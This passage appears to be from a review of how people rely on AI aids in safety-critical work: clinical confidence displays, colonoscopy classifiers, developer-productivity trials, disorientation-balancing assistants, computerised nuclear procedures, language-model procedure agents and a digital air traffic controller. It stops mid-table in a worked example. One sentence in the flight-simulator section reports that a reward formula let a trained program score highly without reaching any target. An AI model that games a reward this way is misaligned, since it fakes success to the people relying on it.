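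Some professionals rarely change their minds in response to AI advice. In the web-based experiment reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of the cases where their first answer was wrong (139 of 1,384). They kept their own correct answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong (487 of 569). The Swedish participants who diagnosed children's eardrums, by contrast, followed good and bad advice about equally readily, and neither group was good at changing its answer only when it should.

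### When the AI displays its certainty

A confidence percentage beside the AI's answer should help operators decide how far to revise their own. It can also change how confident they are in their own judgement. In the laboratory experiments reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed.

Whether moving towards the AI's confidence improves an operator's calibration depends on where the operator starts and what the AI displays. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time but feels 70% sure, and their confidence moves halfway towards the AI's. If the AI displays 50%, the operator's confidence drops to 60%, which matches their accuracy. If it displays 90%, their confidence rises to 80%, and their overconfidence doubles from 10 percentage points to 20. This can happen even if 90% is an accurate measure of how often the AI is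 right.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, people whose calibration got worse took the AI's correct advice less often and made more errors. This would be expected if they had become too sure of their own answers. A display that shows very high confidence might therefore make some operators less willing to accept good advice.

The confidence display may also misstate how reliable the AI is. In the radiography experiment, the software assigned 99.3% confidence to one wrong diagnosis and 83.6% to one correct one. In the conceptual paper *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) warns that a confidence display may reassure clinicians without calibrating their confidence if it ignores missing data or the model's limits. For example, a nurse who sees "97%" cannot tell whether the software had a recent blood test result.

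The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two medical experiments that isolated the effect of displaying the AI's certainty. In one, displaying certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

A confident display does not always mislead people, either. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026) gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 office decisions with AI advice. Several of the effects they predicted for AI confidence, time pressure and confidently wrong advice did not appear. However, each of these features was used only in particular scenarios, so differences in difficulty between scenarios could have hidden an effect. The decisions were also not safety-critical.

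### Confidence during live procedures

The main evidence from live, safety-critical work again comes from colonoscopy. Here the AI classifies a polyp that the endoscopist has already found, and the endoscopist decides whether it is neoplastic, meaning that it is or could become cancer. An endoscopist who is confident that a tiny polyp is harmless may leave it in place.

In *Real-Time AI-Based Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps*, a 2022 multicentre study, endoscopists made 74.2% of their diagnoses with high confidence by eye and 92.6% with the AI. Their sensitivity for neoplastic polyps rose only from 88.4% to 90.4%. This does not prove that the AI made them overconfident, because they may have been too cautious without it. Settling this would require comparing the accuracy of high-confidence diagnoses with and without the AI.

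Using the AI also took about 40 seconds per polyp, according to *Advancements in real-time oncology diagnosis*. An endoscopist can usually spare that time, but a pilot on final approach may not be able to.

Later results for this kind of software vary. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* describes an Italian study in which endoscopists using AI were right 91% of the time when they judged that a tiny polyp in the lowest part of the bowel was not an adenoma. In a Singapore study, the corresponding figure for the AI was 80.6%, so the same confidence would be much riskier there. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* found no difference in sensitivity for adenomas with and without the AI in routine practice between 2021 and 2025, although endoscopists could choose when to use it.

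There is also evidence that AI can make operators' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. In *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence*, endoscopists judged how deeply early bowel cancers had grown. With AI, they gave fewer low-confidence answers, and high confidence was associated with greater accuracy.

### Misjudging how much an aid helps

People can also be wrong about whether an aid improves their work. The best-known example comes from software development, which is neither real-time nor, in this case, safety-critical. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers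 randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

A plausible reason for the error is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes with AI has to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. Similarly, a nurse never sees how she would have judged the same patient without the score.

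The tools in the trial date from February to June 2025, so the slowdown it found is probably out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second.

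METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

People continue to report large benefits from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey did not measure output, so it cannot show how far people still overestimate the benefit.

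### What misplaced confidence does in real time

Greengrass distinguishes between monitoring one's own thinking, which includes sensing how sure to be, and controlling it by deciding to verify, wait, reconsider or stop searching. An operator who wrongly feels sure has no reason to verify or reconsider. AI Frontiers reports that the Ohio State participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They therefore had little reason to check them again.

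As with alerts, whether an operator should check a judgement depends on how likely and how harmful an error is, and on how harmful the delay from checking is. Suppose a check would catch the error, and an uncorrected error is five times as harmful as the delay. The operator should then check whenever the chance of being wrong is above 20%. An operator who feels 90% sure puts that chance at 10% and doesn't check. If they are right only 60% of the time when they feel this sure, the real chance is 40%, and they should have checked.

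Excess confidence can also delay a call for help even when the operator interprets every new sign correctly. For example, a nurse might think the odds that a patient is stable are 4 to 1. If a new reading every five minutes halves those odds, and she calls a doctor when they reach 1 to 1, she will call after ten minutes. If an unjustified "low risk" score had first raised her odds to 16 to 1, she would call after twenty minutes.

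Time pressure may worsen the problem by leaving less time to correct a false impression. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that some studies found over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time pressure influenced decisions. However, none of the confidence experiments above measured how long participants took to call for help or take over, so the length of these delays in practice is unknown.

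According to Lee and Moray, an operator may take over late because they trust the automation too much or trust themselves too little. Warnings about the automation's faults address only the first cause. An operator who knows the automation is failing may still hesitate if they have lost confidence in their manual skills, and practice without the automation would help them more than another warning.

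## Corrective cues for people steering or balancing by hand

A pilot flying by hand normally checks an aid against what she can see and feel. In spatial disorientation this check fails, because her senses mislead her about the aircraft's position or movement. People judge their position and movement by combining sight with signals from the inner ear, muscles and skin. In cloud or darkness a pilot loses sight of the horizon, and the remaining signals can be wrong. In a long, steady turn, for example, the inner ear gradually stops signalling the rotation, so the pilot may feel level while the aircraft is banked.

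*Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration report on general aviation (mostly private and other non-airline flying). The report attributed 367 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2021 to spatial disorientation, out of 26,535 accidents of all kinds, and linked them to pilots with less than 500 hours of experience.

An aid that measures tilt with the aircraft's own sensors is not subject to these illusions. Unlike a nurse, who should weigh a risk score against what she has seen in the patient, a disoriented pilot may have to act quickly on the aid's cues even when they contradict everything she feels.

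### Balancing without a sense of position

Researchers at Brandeis University study this problem with a motorised chair that behaves like a pole balanced on its end. A blindfolded participant tries to keep it at the balance point with a joystick. The further the chair tilts, the faster it accelerates away:

angular acceleration = 600 × sin(tilt), in degrees per second squared

At a tilt of 5°, the chair accelerates at about 52 degrees per second squared. If the participant did nothing, it would go from rest at 5° to 60° in about one second. A tilt of 60° counts as a crash, after which the chair returns to the balance point.

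When the chair is upright, participants can feel gravity pulling them to one side as they tilt. When they lie on their backs and roll parallel to the floor, gravity pulls at right angles to the movement, so they can't use it to sense their tilt. In that position, 90% of participants reported disorientation, and all of them drifted away from the balance point without correcting it properly.

A cheaper version runs on a computer screen, where a disc of dots rolls according to the same equation. Between frames, half the dots move together and the other half jump at random. Participants can see how fast the disc is turning but have trouble telling how far it is from upright. They often make destabilising movements, which means pushing the joystick in the direction the disc is already tilted and falling.

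### Simulated pilots and two families of assistant

*Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 AI assistants on simulated pilots before trying any on people. The six simulated pilots were neural networks trained on recordings of 34 people in the chair and of others doing the screen task. They represented good, medium and bad performers in each version of the task. Each simulated pilot accepted an assistant's suggestion 80% of the time and carried it out slightly inaccurately after about 0.4 seconds.

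Five assistants used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The standard reward was zero within 30° of upright. Beyond that, it was:

reward = −(tilt² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.01 × joystick deflection²)

The standard programs learned to turn the pendulum straight to the balance point and hold it there. The other 21 assistants were networks that learned to predict a person's next joystick movement. They balanced less well, swaying and making small, intermittent corrections as people do. In one comparison with a real person's movements, such a network had a typical error of 0.013 and a reinforcement-learning program called DDPG had one of 0.803, where 1 is full deflection.

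The best assistant in the simulations, SAC-AIRL, combined the two approaches by using reinforcement learning with a reward inferred from recordings of good human performers. For the three simulated pilots from the screen task, it reduced destabilising movements from 53–63% of all movements to 17–24%.

The assistants helped weak pilots most. SAC, another standard reinforcement-learning program, cut the bad chair pilot's crashes from 27 to 2 but left the good chair pilot's crashes unchanged at 7. But LSTM, a network that imitated good performers, raised the medium chair pilot's crashes from 9 to 23.

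### The 2024 experiment with 20 people

Mannan and colleagues then tested the five most promising assistants on 20 healthy adults in the screen task. Each participant balanced the pendulum alone for three 30-second trials, then with arrows on the screen showing which way the AI would push. Next they swapped roles, and the AI controlled the pendulum while the participant suggested corrections with the joystick. The researchers retrained the assistants on the moments when person and AI had disagreed about direction. About a week later, participants balanced alone, then with a different assistant, then with a retrained version of that assistant.

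The table combines results from the simulation and the human experiment. The crash totals add up the published results for all six simulated pilots, who balanced for nine minutes in all. The trust ratings are for the assistants in the second session, before retraining.

| Assistant | How it learned | Crashes by simulated pilots | Average disagreements with people | People reporting high trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
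| None | | 123 | | |
| SAC | Reinforcement | 48 | 69 | 1 of 4 |
| DDPG | Reinforcement | 55 | 132 | 0 of 4 |
| SAC-AIRL | Reinforcement, with a reward inferred from people | 37 | 59 | 0 of 4 |
| MLP | Imitation | 91 | 28 | 2 of 4 |
| LSTM | Imitation | 125 | 28 | 2 of 4 |

The paper concludes that the reinforcement-learning assistants were more effective but that people trusted and preferred them less. The results for simulated pilots support the claim about effectiveness well. Among people, these assistants also reduced crashes more in the first session, but their advantage often disappeared or reversed after retraining. The retrained imitation networks were often better at reducing speed and swaying, while DDPG tended to make people move faster.

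The evidence on trust is thin. One of the 12 people with a reinforcement-learning assistant reported high trust, compared with four of the eight with an imitation network. In an exact test, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance was about one in nine. After retraining, three of 12 and three of eight reported high trust.

The preference result is weaker still, because participants compared the original and retrained versions of the same assistant, not the two families. Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred the retrained version and three the original. Participants always used the retrained version last, so some may have preferred it because they had become more comfortable with the task.

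The assistants people trusted most were also not the ones they followed most often. Mannan and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the participant pushed in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds, which would include some coincidences. By this measure, participants followed 44% of suggestions overall, 53% of those from DDPG and 32% of those from MLP. They followed retrained assistants slightly less often than the originals, even though they rated the retrained ones somewhat higher on trust.

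Help and trust conflict, probably because the most useful suggestions are often the most surprising. Someone who wrongly believes the pendulum is upright sees no reason for a large push, so a suggestion to make one looks like a mistake. A network that imitates people is more likely to suggest what the participant was about to do anyway, so its suggestions are easier to agree with but add less.

### When person and AI correct each other

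Retraining an assistant on disagreements should make its advice more acceptable. Mannan and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing*, turned the procedure into a system that a person can use in one sitting. The person first balances alone, then with the AI's arrows. The AI then balances alone, and again while the person corrects it with the joystick. The software retrains the AI on their disagreements in about 30 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the person can repeat the corrections until satisfied.

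By design, the system uses the confusing dots while the person corrects the AI, so that the AI learns from someone who is disoriented. This may teach it how people move when disoriented, but the person may also be wrong about which way to push. If the AI learns those errors, it will agree with the person more often but be less useful. The paper demonstrates the system with plots from one participant, who swayed less with the AI's help, and gives no group results that would show how often this happens.

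In one experiment in Mannan's dissertation, a network that had imitated bad performers made better movements near the crash limit after retraining. But in the next experiment, which used a more complicated flying task, retraining on human data made the AI perform worse.

### Arrows and ghost planes in a flight simulator

In this experiment, 26 people flew a simulated plane through a series of floating targets in a fixed order. They controlled only roll and pitch, and the software kept the speed constant. They flew for five minutes without an aid and five minutes with each of two aids, an arrow pointing to the next target and a "ghost plane" that showed how an AI would roll or pitch to get there. They returned seven to ten days later to try a retrained ghost plane.

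In the second session, participants also flew with a just-in-time version, which appeared only when a model estimated the risk of an imminent crash at 30% or more, or when the target had been out of view for over 30 seconds. They rated their trust in each aid from 1 to 7, and its effect on their performance on a scale where 4 meant no effect.

| Aid | Trust | Perceived effect | Targets reached, compared with flying alone | Extreme joystick movements |
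| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow | 5.50 | 5.69 | More | More |
| Ghost plane | 3.73 | 4.04 | No significant change | More |
| Retrained ghost plane | 3.38 | 4.00 | No significant change | More |
| Retrained ghost plane, just in time | 4.00 | 4.65 | No significant change | No significant change |

The arrow was the most trusted aid and the only one that significantly increased the number of targets reached. So people don't always trust an aid less when it helps more. The arrow was easy to understand and let people do the flying themselves, whereas the ghost plane required them to keep matching its movements. None of the aids significantly reduced crashes.

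About 84% of participants preferred the just-in-time ghost plane to the continuous one, which some called distracting and mentally exhausting. Participants also trusted the just-in-time version more, but crashes and targets reached did not differ significantly between the two. Mannan concludes that people trust help that is intuitive and unobtrusive even when it does not improve their performance. The preference may still be reasonable, because participants did about as well with fewer interruptions, and only the continuous version led them to make significantly more extreme joystick movements.

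The dissertation also argues that people trust an AI more when it behaves more like a person, but the flight experiment provides little support for this. Mannan measured the distance between the AI's flying and that of the best participants. Retraining the AI on participants' successful flights raised this distance from 10.62 to 11.56, so the AI became less human-like. Trust fell from 3.73 to 3.38, as the theory predicts, but the fall was not statistically significant.

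Making the AI more human-like also reduced its performance. The version closest to human flying, with a distance of 10.24, completed the course only twice in a five-minute test, while the original AI completed it seven times. Another version, trained on both failed and successful flights, earned the highest average reward without reaching a single target. The reward formula also gave points for being near a target, so a program could score well without reaching one.

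The ghost plane seemed to help participants of middling ability most, while the four best often did worse with it. Mannan sorted participants by their performance on their first solo flight and used that same flight as the baseline for measuring the effect of the aids in the first session. Someone who had an unusually good first flight would probably have done worse on the next one with or without the ghost plane, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

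### How much time a cue leaves

A cue must come early enough to be useful, but not so early that it becomes a nuisance. In the balancing experiment, the arrows appeared when the tilt passed 15°, or when it passed 12° and the predicted crash risk was above 80%. Mannan and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because the crash predictor gave many false alarms, which could have made people stop trusting the assistant.

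This leaves the person very little time to respond. By the pendulum equation, a disc at rest at 15° reaches 60° in about two-thirds of a second if nobody corrects it. A person with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds starts to push when the tilt is already about 29°. The person has even less time if the disc is already falling when the arrow appears.

The just-in-time ghost plane may have had the same problem. Its crash predictor looked only half a second ahead, so a person who took 0.4 seconds to react might have had a tenth of a second to prevent a crash. This could explain why people liked the timing but did not crash less often. An earlier warning would give them more time but probably also produce more false alarms.

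One way around this trade-off is to show operators their position continuously and let them decide when to act. Brandeis researchers tried this with vibration, which also leaves the eyes free, by attaching four small vibrating devices to each arm from shoulder to wrist. One device vibrates at a time, on the side towards which the chair has tilted, starting at the shoulder beyond 1° and moving down the arm at 7°, 15° and 31°. The cues follow a fixed rule and don't use AI, but they show how people respond when a correct cue contradicts what they feel.

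### When the cue contradicts the body

Vimal, Panic and colleagues (2023), in *Vibrotactile feedback as a countermeasure for spatial disorientation*, tested the vibrations on blindfolded people lying on their backs in the chair. Participants with vibrations balanced better than those without, but never as well as people sitting upright. Many reported that the vibrations indicated a different position from the one they felt they were in.

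The only participants who kept improving had trained upright with the balance point shifted away from the direction of gravity, so they had to follow the vibrations even when these conflicted with what they felt. Practice with vibrations that matched what people felt did not prepare them for a conflict between the two.

*The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust when balancing* (Vimal, DiZio and Lackner, 2025) varied how much help gravity gave by tilting the chair back so that the pull of gravity in the plane of movement matched that on Mars or the Moon, or disappeared. All 26 participants balanced worse as this pull weakened, but the 13 who received vibrations did better than the 13 who did not, especially at low gravity. The vibrations did not make participants feel less confused about their position or speed.

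Participants' trust in the vibrations stayed at about 80 to 85 out of 100, even as their balancing got worse. Vimal and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and effectiveness, but the high trust was justified, because participants were asked whether the vibrations correctly indicated the balance point, which they did. Participants struggled to turn that information into the right movement quickly enough.

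Another 13 people practised with vibrations in the lunar position for 16 trials. At first they performed much worse than they had upright, but by the end they had returned to their upright level on most measures. They still drifted and felt confused about their position. People can therefore learn to act on a cue that conflicts with their senses, but the false sensation may remain.

### From the pendulum to the aircraft

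The screen experiments reproduced only part of spatial disorientation. Participants sat still at a desk, so they had no false sensation of turning from their inner ears. They lacked information about the pendulum's position, whereas a disoriented pilot may have a strong but mistaken feeling about where she is. The flight simulator also ran on an ordinary monitor, with an altitude meter and an artificial horizon, which shows an aircraft's tilt. It therefore tested AI guidance in a difficult flying task more than recovery from disorientation.

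The chair creates false sensations, but it moves in only one direction at a time. A pilot has to control roll, pitch, yaw and speed while navigating and talking to controllers. These extra demands could make a simple cue more valuable or leave the pilot less attention for following it. An aircraft usually departs from level flight more slowly than the pendulum falls from upright, so the time limits calculated above do not apply directly to flying.

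*Vibrotactile Feedback Improves Manual Control of Tilt After Spaceflight* (Clément, Reschke and Wood, 2018) tested 11 astronauts soon after short missions. Spaceflight had changed their sense of balance and impaired their control of tilt. Their control improved when they wore devices around the torso that vibrated if they tilted too far, and it returned to normal within one or two days of landing. This is some evidence for the use of vibration cues by trained professionals, but not for the use of AI to choose corrective movements.

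None of the balancing experiments compared the AI with a basic arrow that points towards upright whenever the tilt passes a fixed limit. The AI received the exact tilt, so a simple rule could have used the same information. Aircraft already have an artificial horizon, and the experiments cannot show how much an AI's suggestions would add for a pilot who knows how to use it.

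## AI that selects or carries out procedure steps

After returning an aircraft to level flight, a pilot may still have to deal with the fault that caused the trouble, usually by following a checklist. Control-room crews in nuclear and chemical plants also follow written procedures in an emergency. Software can now choose the procedure, look up the readings it calls for, or carry out its steps. This reduces operators' work, but it can also give them less reason to check the plant's condition themselves.

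### What a written procedure does

An emergency procedure is a fixed sequence of instructions for bringing a plant to a safe state. *Eye-Tracking Evidence for TACOM-Based Assessment of Procedural Task Complexity* divides the operators' work into confirming information, diagnosing the state of the plant and operating controls. Operators who miss an action, make a judgement too late or do steps out of order may deal with an accident less effectively.

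The order of steps matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. A crew that shuts off a steam generator before confirming which one is leaking may shut off a healthy one. The instruction to confirm a reading also gives the operator a reason to look at the gauge even when she feels sure of it. When one person reads each step aloud and another reports the result, the whole crew knows which step they have reached, so a colleague can notice a skipped step or take over halfway through.

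Paper procedures have serious drawbacks, though. Operators have to find the right pages by hand, which can confuse them when two accidents overlap. Because paper can't show the current state of the plant, they also have to look up every reading on a separate display.

The measure of procedure difficulty used in the eye-tracking paper has five factors: the amount of information, the number of actions, the logical relations between steps, the system knowledge required, and how hard it is to establish criteria for judgement. Software can easily reduce the first two by displaying readings and carrying out actions. That does not help an operator who knows too little about the system to see that the procedure doesn't fit the accident.

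### From paper to automated steps

The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, distinguishes three kinds of computerised procedure.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What is left to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | Nothing | Finds the procedure, looks up readings, judges each step and acts |
| Electronic procedure | Displays the pages, possibly with links between procedures | The same, with less searching for pages |
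| Computer-based procedure | Also displays the readings for the current step, and may work out whether its conditions hold | Checks the result, decides and acts |
| Computer-based procedure with automation | Also carries out a series of steps on command | Authorises the steps and monitors them |

Automated steps can run in two ways. Under management by consent, the software acts when the operator tells it to. Under management by exception, it continues by itself unless particular circumstances arise, and the operator approves only critical decisions or intervenes.

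Ordinary software can do all of this by following rules engineers wrote in advance. AI becomes useful when the system has to infer which fault has occurred or adapt the steps to the situation. Much of the evidence on operators comes from the simpler systems, but it is still relevant to AI because an operator can lose track of a procedure whichever kind of software is running it.

### Better performance with less awareness

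*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none with experience of operating a plant, dealt with a simulated steam generator tube rupture, in which radioactive water from the reactor leaks through a broken tube into the circuit that makes steam for the turbine. If operators respond too late, the steam generator can overfill and radioactive coolant can escape into the environment.

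After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student used all three kinds of procedure in random order. The researchers froze each run once for three minutes and asked about all three parts of situation awareness. After each run, students rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six scales.

| Measure | Electronic compared with paper | Computer-based compared with paper |
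| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational performance score | +6.6 | +21.9 |
| Workload score | −0.45 | −1.06 |
| Perceiving what is happening | −9.4 percentage points | −18.8 points |
| Understanding it | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Projecting what comes next | −4.4 points (not significant) | −18.1 points |
| Situation awareness overall | −5.3 points (not significant) | −16.5 points |

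The most automated version improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. Even this version only displayed the relevant readings and systems for each step. The students still performed every step themselves, so the experiment cannot show what happens when software performs them.

When Qing and colleagues analysed the six workload scales separately, only physical demand differed significantly, so the lower overall workload may mainly reflect less clicking and searching rather than less thinking. The paper also does not define the performance score, which makes it hard to tell how much a gain of 21.9 matters.

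Qing and colleagues think that students with the computer-based procedure concentrated on one screen and paid less attention to the other three. They also suggest that students relaxed because they depended on the system. Concentrating on one screen is enough to explain the drop in perception. The students need not have been careless, since they already had the readings they needed and had little reason to look elsewhere. Their understanding may have held up because it came from their training.

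With the right procedure, the students performed better but knew less about the rest of the plant. That knowledge would matter more if the procedure were wrong or a second fault appeared. A real crew might lose less awareness than a student working alone if someone kept watching the other displays.

### When more automation does not reduce workload

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on software that did more than display readings. The report has a 2022 series number but cites work from 2024. Each participant acted as a reactor operator in a crew of three, and researchers following a script played the other two members.

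The first experiment compared management by consent with management by exception in a modified procedure for the loss of all AC power. Participants checked the state of equipment, watched instruments for abnormal values and operated controls. They also had to acknowledge changes on separate gauges, as a measure of their spare attention. The second experiment used a more complex procedure, in which participants matched the turbine's output to grid demand while the researchers varied the workload.

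Management by exception did not consistently reduce workload, and participants responded faster in some tasks but not in others. They sometimes felt more hurried, especially in the simpler tasks. This may be because operators set the pace when they have to approve each action, but have to keep up with the software when they supervise it.

Participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Those who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and performed more variably. Brain and heart measurements showed some effects that the questionnaires missed, so plants that only ask operators how busy they feel may overlook part of their workload.

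Earlier experiments that Watkins and colleagues review also had mixed results. In a 2009 experiment, automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not during alarm resetting. In another, resetting alarms automatically was faster and took less effort, but experienced operators preferred to reset them by hand. In a 2023 experiment in a simplified reactor simulator, more advanced computer-based procedures improved performance and reduced workload in some cases.

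Showing operators what the automation is doing may restore some of the awareness they lose, but it gives them one more thing to watch. In a 2010 control-room experiment, a more transparent display increased operators' situation awareness and trust but did not improve overall performance, and they became worse at detecting disturbances. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three full-scope simulator studies with licensed crews and reports apparent benefits when the automation worked on individual components such as controllers and interlocks.

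### Decision support in a simulated chemical plant

An AI aid can also shorten a procedure to fit the fault. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested such an aid in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis covered 87 of them.

The researchers divided participants into four groups and added one kind of support at a time. The first group had paper procedures and unfiltered alarms. The second had paper procedures and a system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the same alarm system, but with procedures on screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus an AI aid that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed a much shorter set of recovery steps.

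Each participant faced three faults. In two, a failure in the nitrogen supply or its controls lowered the pressure in a methanol tank and set off few alarms. In the third, the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator supposedly fixed it.

| Support added | Effect in the two tank faults | Effect in the alarm flood |
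| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm filtering | Fewer alarms in one of the two | Fewer failures, and participants kept the reactor stable for longer |
| On-screen procedures | Faster correction in one, more consistent performance in the other | Participants acknowledged fewer alarms |
| AI aid | Faster reaction and recovery in both, with fewer alarms | Participants acknowledged more alarms, with no other significant change |

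The AI aid helped with the two simpler faults. Participants who had the aid took manual control sooner and recovered the tank pressure faster. In one of these faults they also silenced and acknowledged fewer alarms, probably because they dealt with the problem before it set off more.

A simple early alarm might have produced part of the gain, because the aid gave an early warning as well as shorter instructions, and the researchers measured reaction time from the start of the fault. The aid did not significantly change how many participants ultimately failed in any of the three scenarios, so its benefit was mainly speed.

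In the alarm flood, filtering the alarms appears to have helped more than adding AI. This result is tentative because Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 statistical tests for each pair of groups, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, they could also have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. The pattern is still plausible, because a shorter list of steps is most useful when those steps end the problem, and in this scenario nobody in the control room could end it.

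The group comparisons cover behaviour and results, but not workload or situation awareness. Participants with the AI aid opened fewer procedures in one of the tank faults, which could mean they had less to read or checked less. They did not open significantly fewer plant displays in any scenario, so the comparisons show no sign of the narrower search that Qing and colleagues suspected. However, the number of displays opened does not show what participants noticed on them.

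### Language-model agents for nuclear procedures

A language model can turn readings and written instructions into advice in ordinary sentences. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant, built for a laboratory rig at Texas A&M University. The rig imitates a reactor's cooling circuits with pumps, heat exchangers and electric heaters, and contains no nuclear fuel.

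A user types a question, and the software passes it to ChatGPT with a description of the rig, operating instructions and the current readings. The model plans how to answer, calls analysis tools if needed, and returns an explanation or recommendation. Lim and colleagues report that a separate forecasting network predicted temperatures with a typical error of 1.42 °C. This figure does not measure the quality of the language model's advice or whether operators made better decisions.

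*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University that is closer to an agent guiding an operator through a procedure. One network identifies the fault from plant data, and another part of the software converts the written procedure into a map of the screens and buttons that each step requires. A simulated operator then estimates how long the steps will take, and a language model helps to estimate how likely a person is to make a mistake. The system may help with minor navigation between screens if the risk is low, but if it is high, the system can only suggest actions, which a human has to approve.

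Part of the risk is that the operator will run out of time. The system assumes that the time required follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a spread of 0.28. If the available time is fixed:

chance of running out of time = 1 − Φ(ln(available time ÷ median time required) ÷ 0.28)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the steps usually take five minutes and seven are available, the chance of running out of time is about 11%. If they actually take six minutes, it is 29%. A one-minute error in the simulated operator's timing could change whether the system treats a task as safe.

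Xiao and colleagues recruited three graduate students to test the system on a reactor simulator, although they later refer to six participants. They report that the system's predicted times closely matched the students' actual times, and that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. One stretch of screen navigation took 11 consecutive interactions, which suggests the burden a digital control room can create.

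These results suggest that the software can describe how people work through a procedure. The researchers did not compare operators with and without the software, so the results do not show that it helps. The researchers also did not test whether people would reject a bad suggestion. Estimating the risk of error can take up to 150 seconds, which may be too long when the plant is changing quickly.

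The approval rule requires human approval when the system rates the operator as overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when the operator is least able to examine a suggestion. Sending the request to a less busy colleague might be safer.

### Germany's digital air traffic controller

Software can also be responsible for particular aircraft rather than particular steps. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a digital controller called DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, according to Hamburg Aviation's *DLR LOKI Symposium 2026*). Silicon Saxony's *AI Opens Up New Possibilities for Air Traffic Control and the Cockpit* (2026) reports that DIRC works in a team with human controllers.

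The motive is partly a shortage of staff. *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* estimates that delays from air traffic control constraints in Europe cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year, and that employing controllers costs about €2.9 billion. Two controllers usually manage each sector. In earlier German simulations, one controller with assistance tools could handle up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity, but the many new tools added to the workload.

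The digital controller was a response to that problem. It sends instructions directly to the aircraft it can handle and leaves the others to the human controller, so she does not have to approve every instruction. But the two sets of aircraft still share the same airspace, and if a flight becomes too difficult for the software, she may have to take over an aircraft that she has not been instructing.

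DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* presents the system as a way to make air transport more flexible and efficient while people remain in control. Handling more traffic in a simulation would support the efficiency claim, but to show that people remain in control, researchers would also need to measure how well controllers know the flights the software is handling and how quickly they notice its mistakes. A sector staffed by one controller and a digital partner also has one fewer person to notice mistakes.

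In autumn 2025, DLR had 21 commercial pilots fly in a simulator with AIR-DA, an assistant that helps pilots follow controllers' instructions. DLR designed the study to measure workload, situation awareness and decision-making (DLR, 2025).

### Worked example: the wrong procedure

Suppose a tube ruptures in a steam generator and pressure in the reactor falls, but the radiation monitor on the generator's steam line has failed and gives a normal reading. From these two readings, an AI aid wrongly concludes that a pipe is leaking inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and opens the procedure for that accident. In this simplified example, that procedure lacks a step that the correct one includes, which is to isolate the damaged steam generator.

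Two other readings contradict the AI. Containment pressure is normal, although a leaking pipe would raise it, and the water level in the damaged steam generator is rising.

| Arrangement | Check that could catch the error | How the check could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
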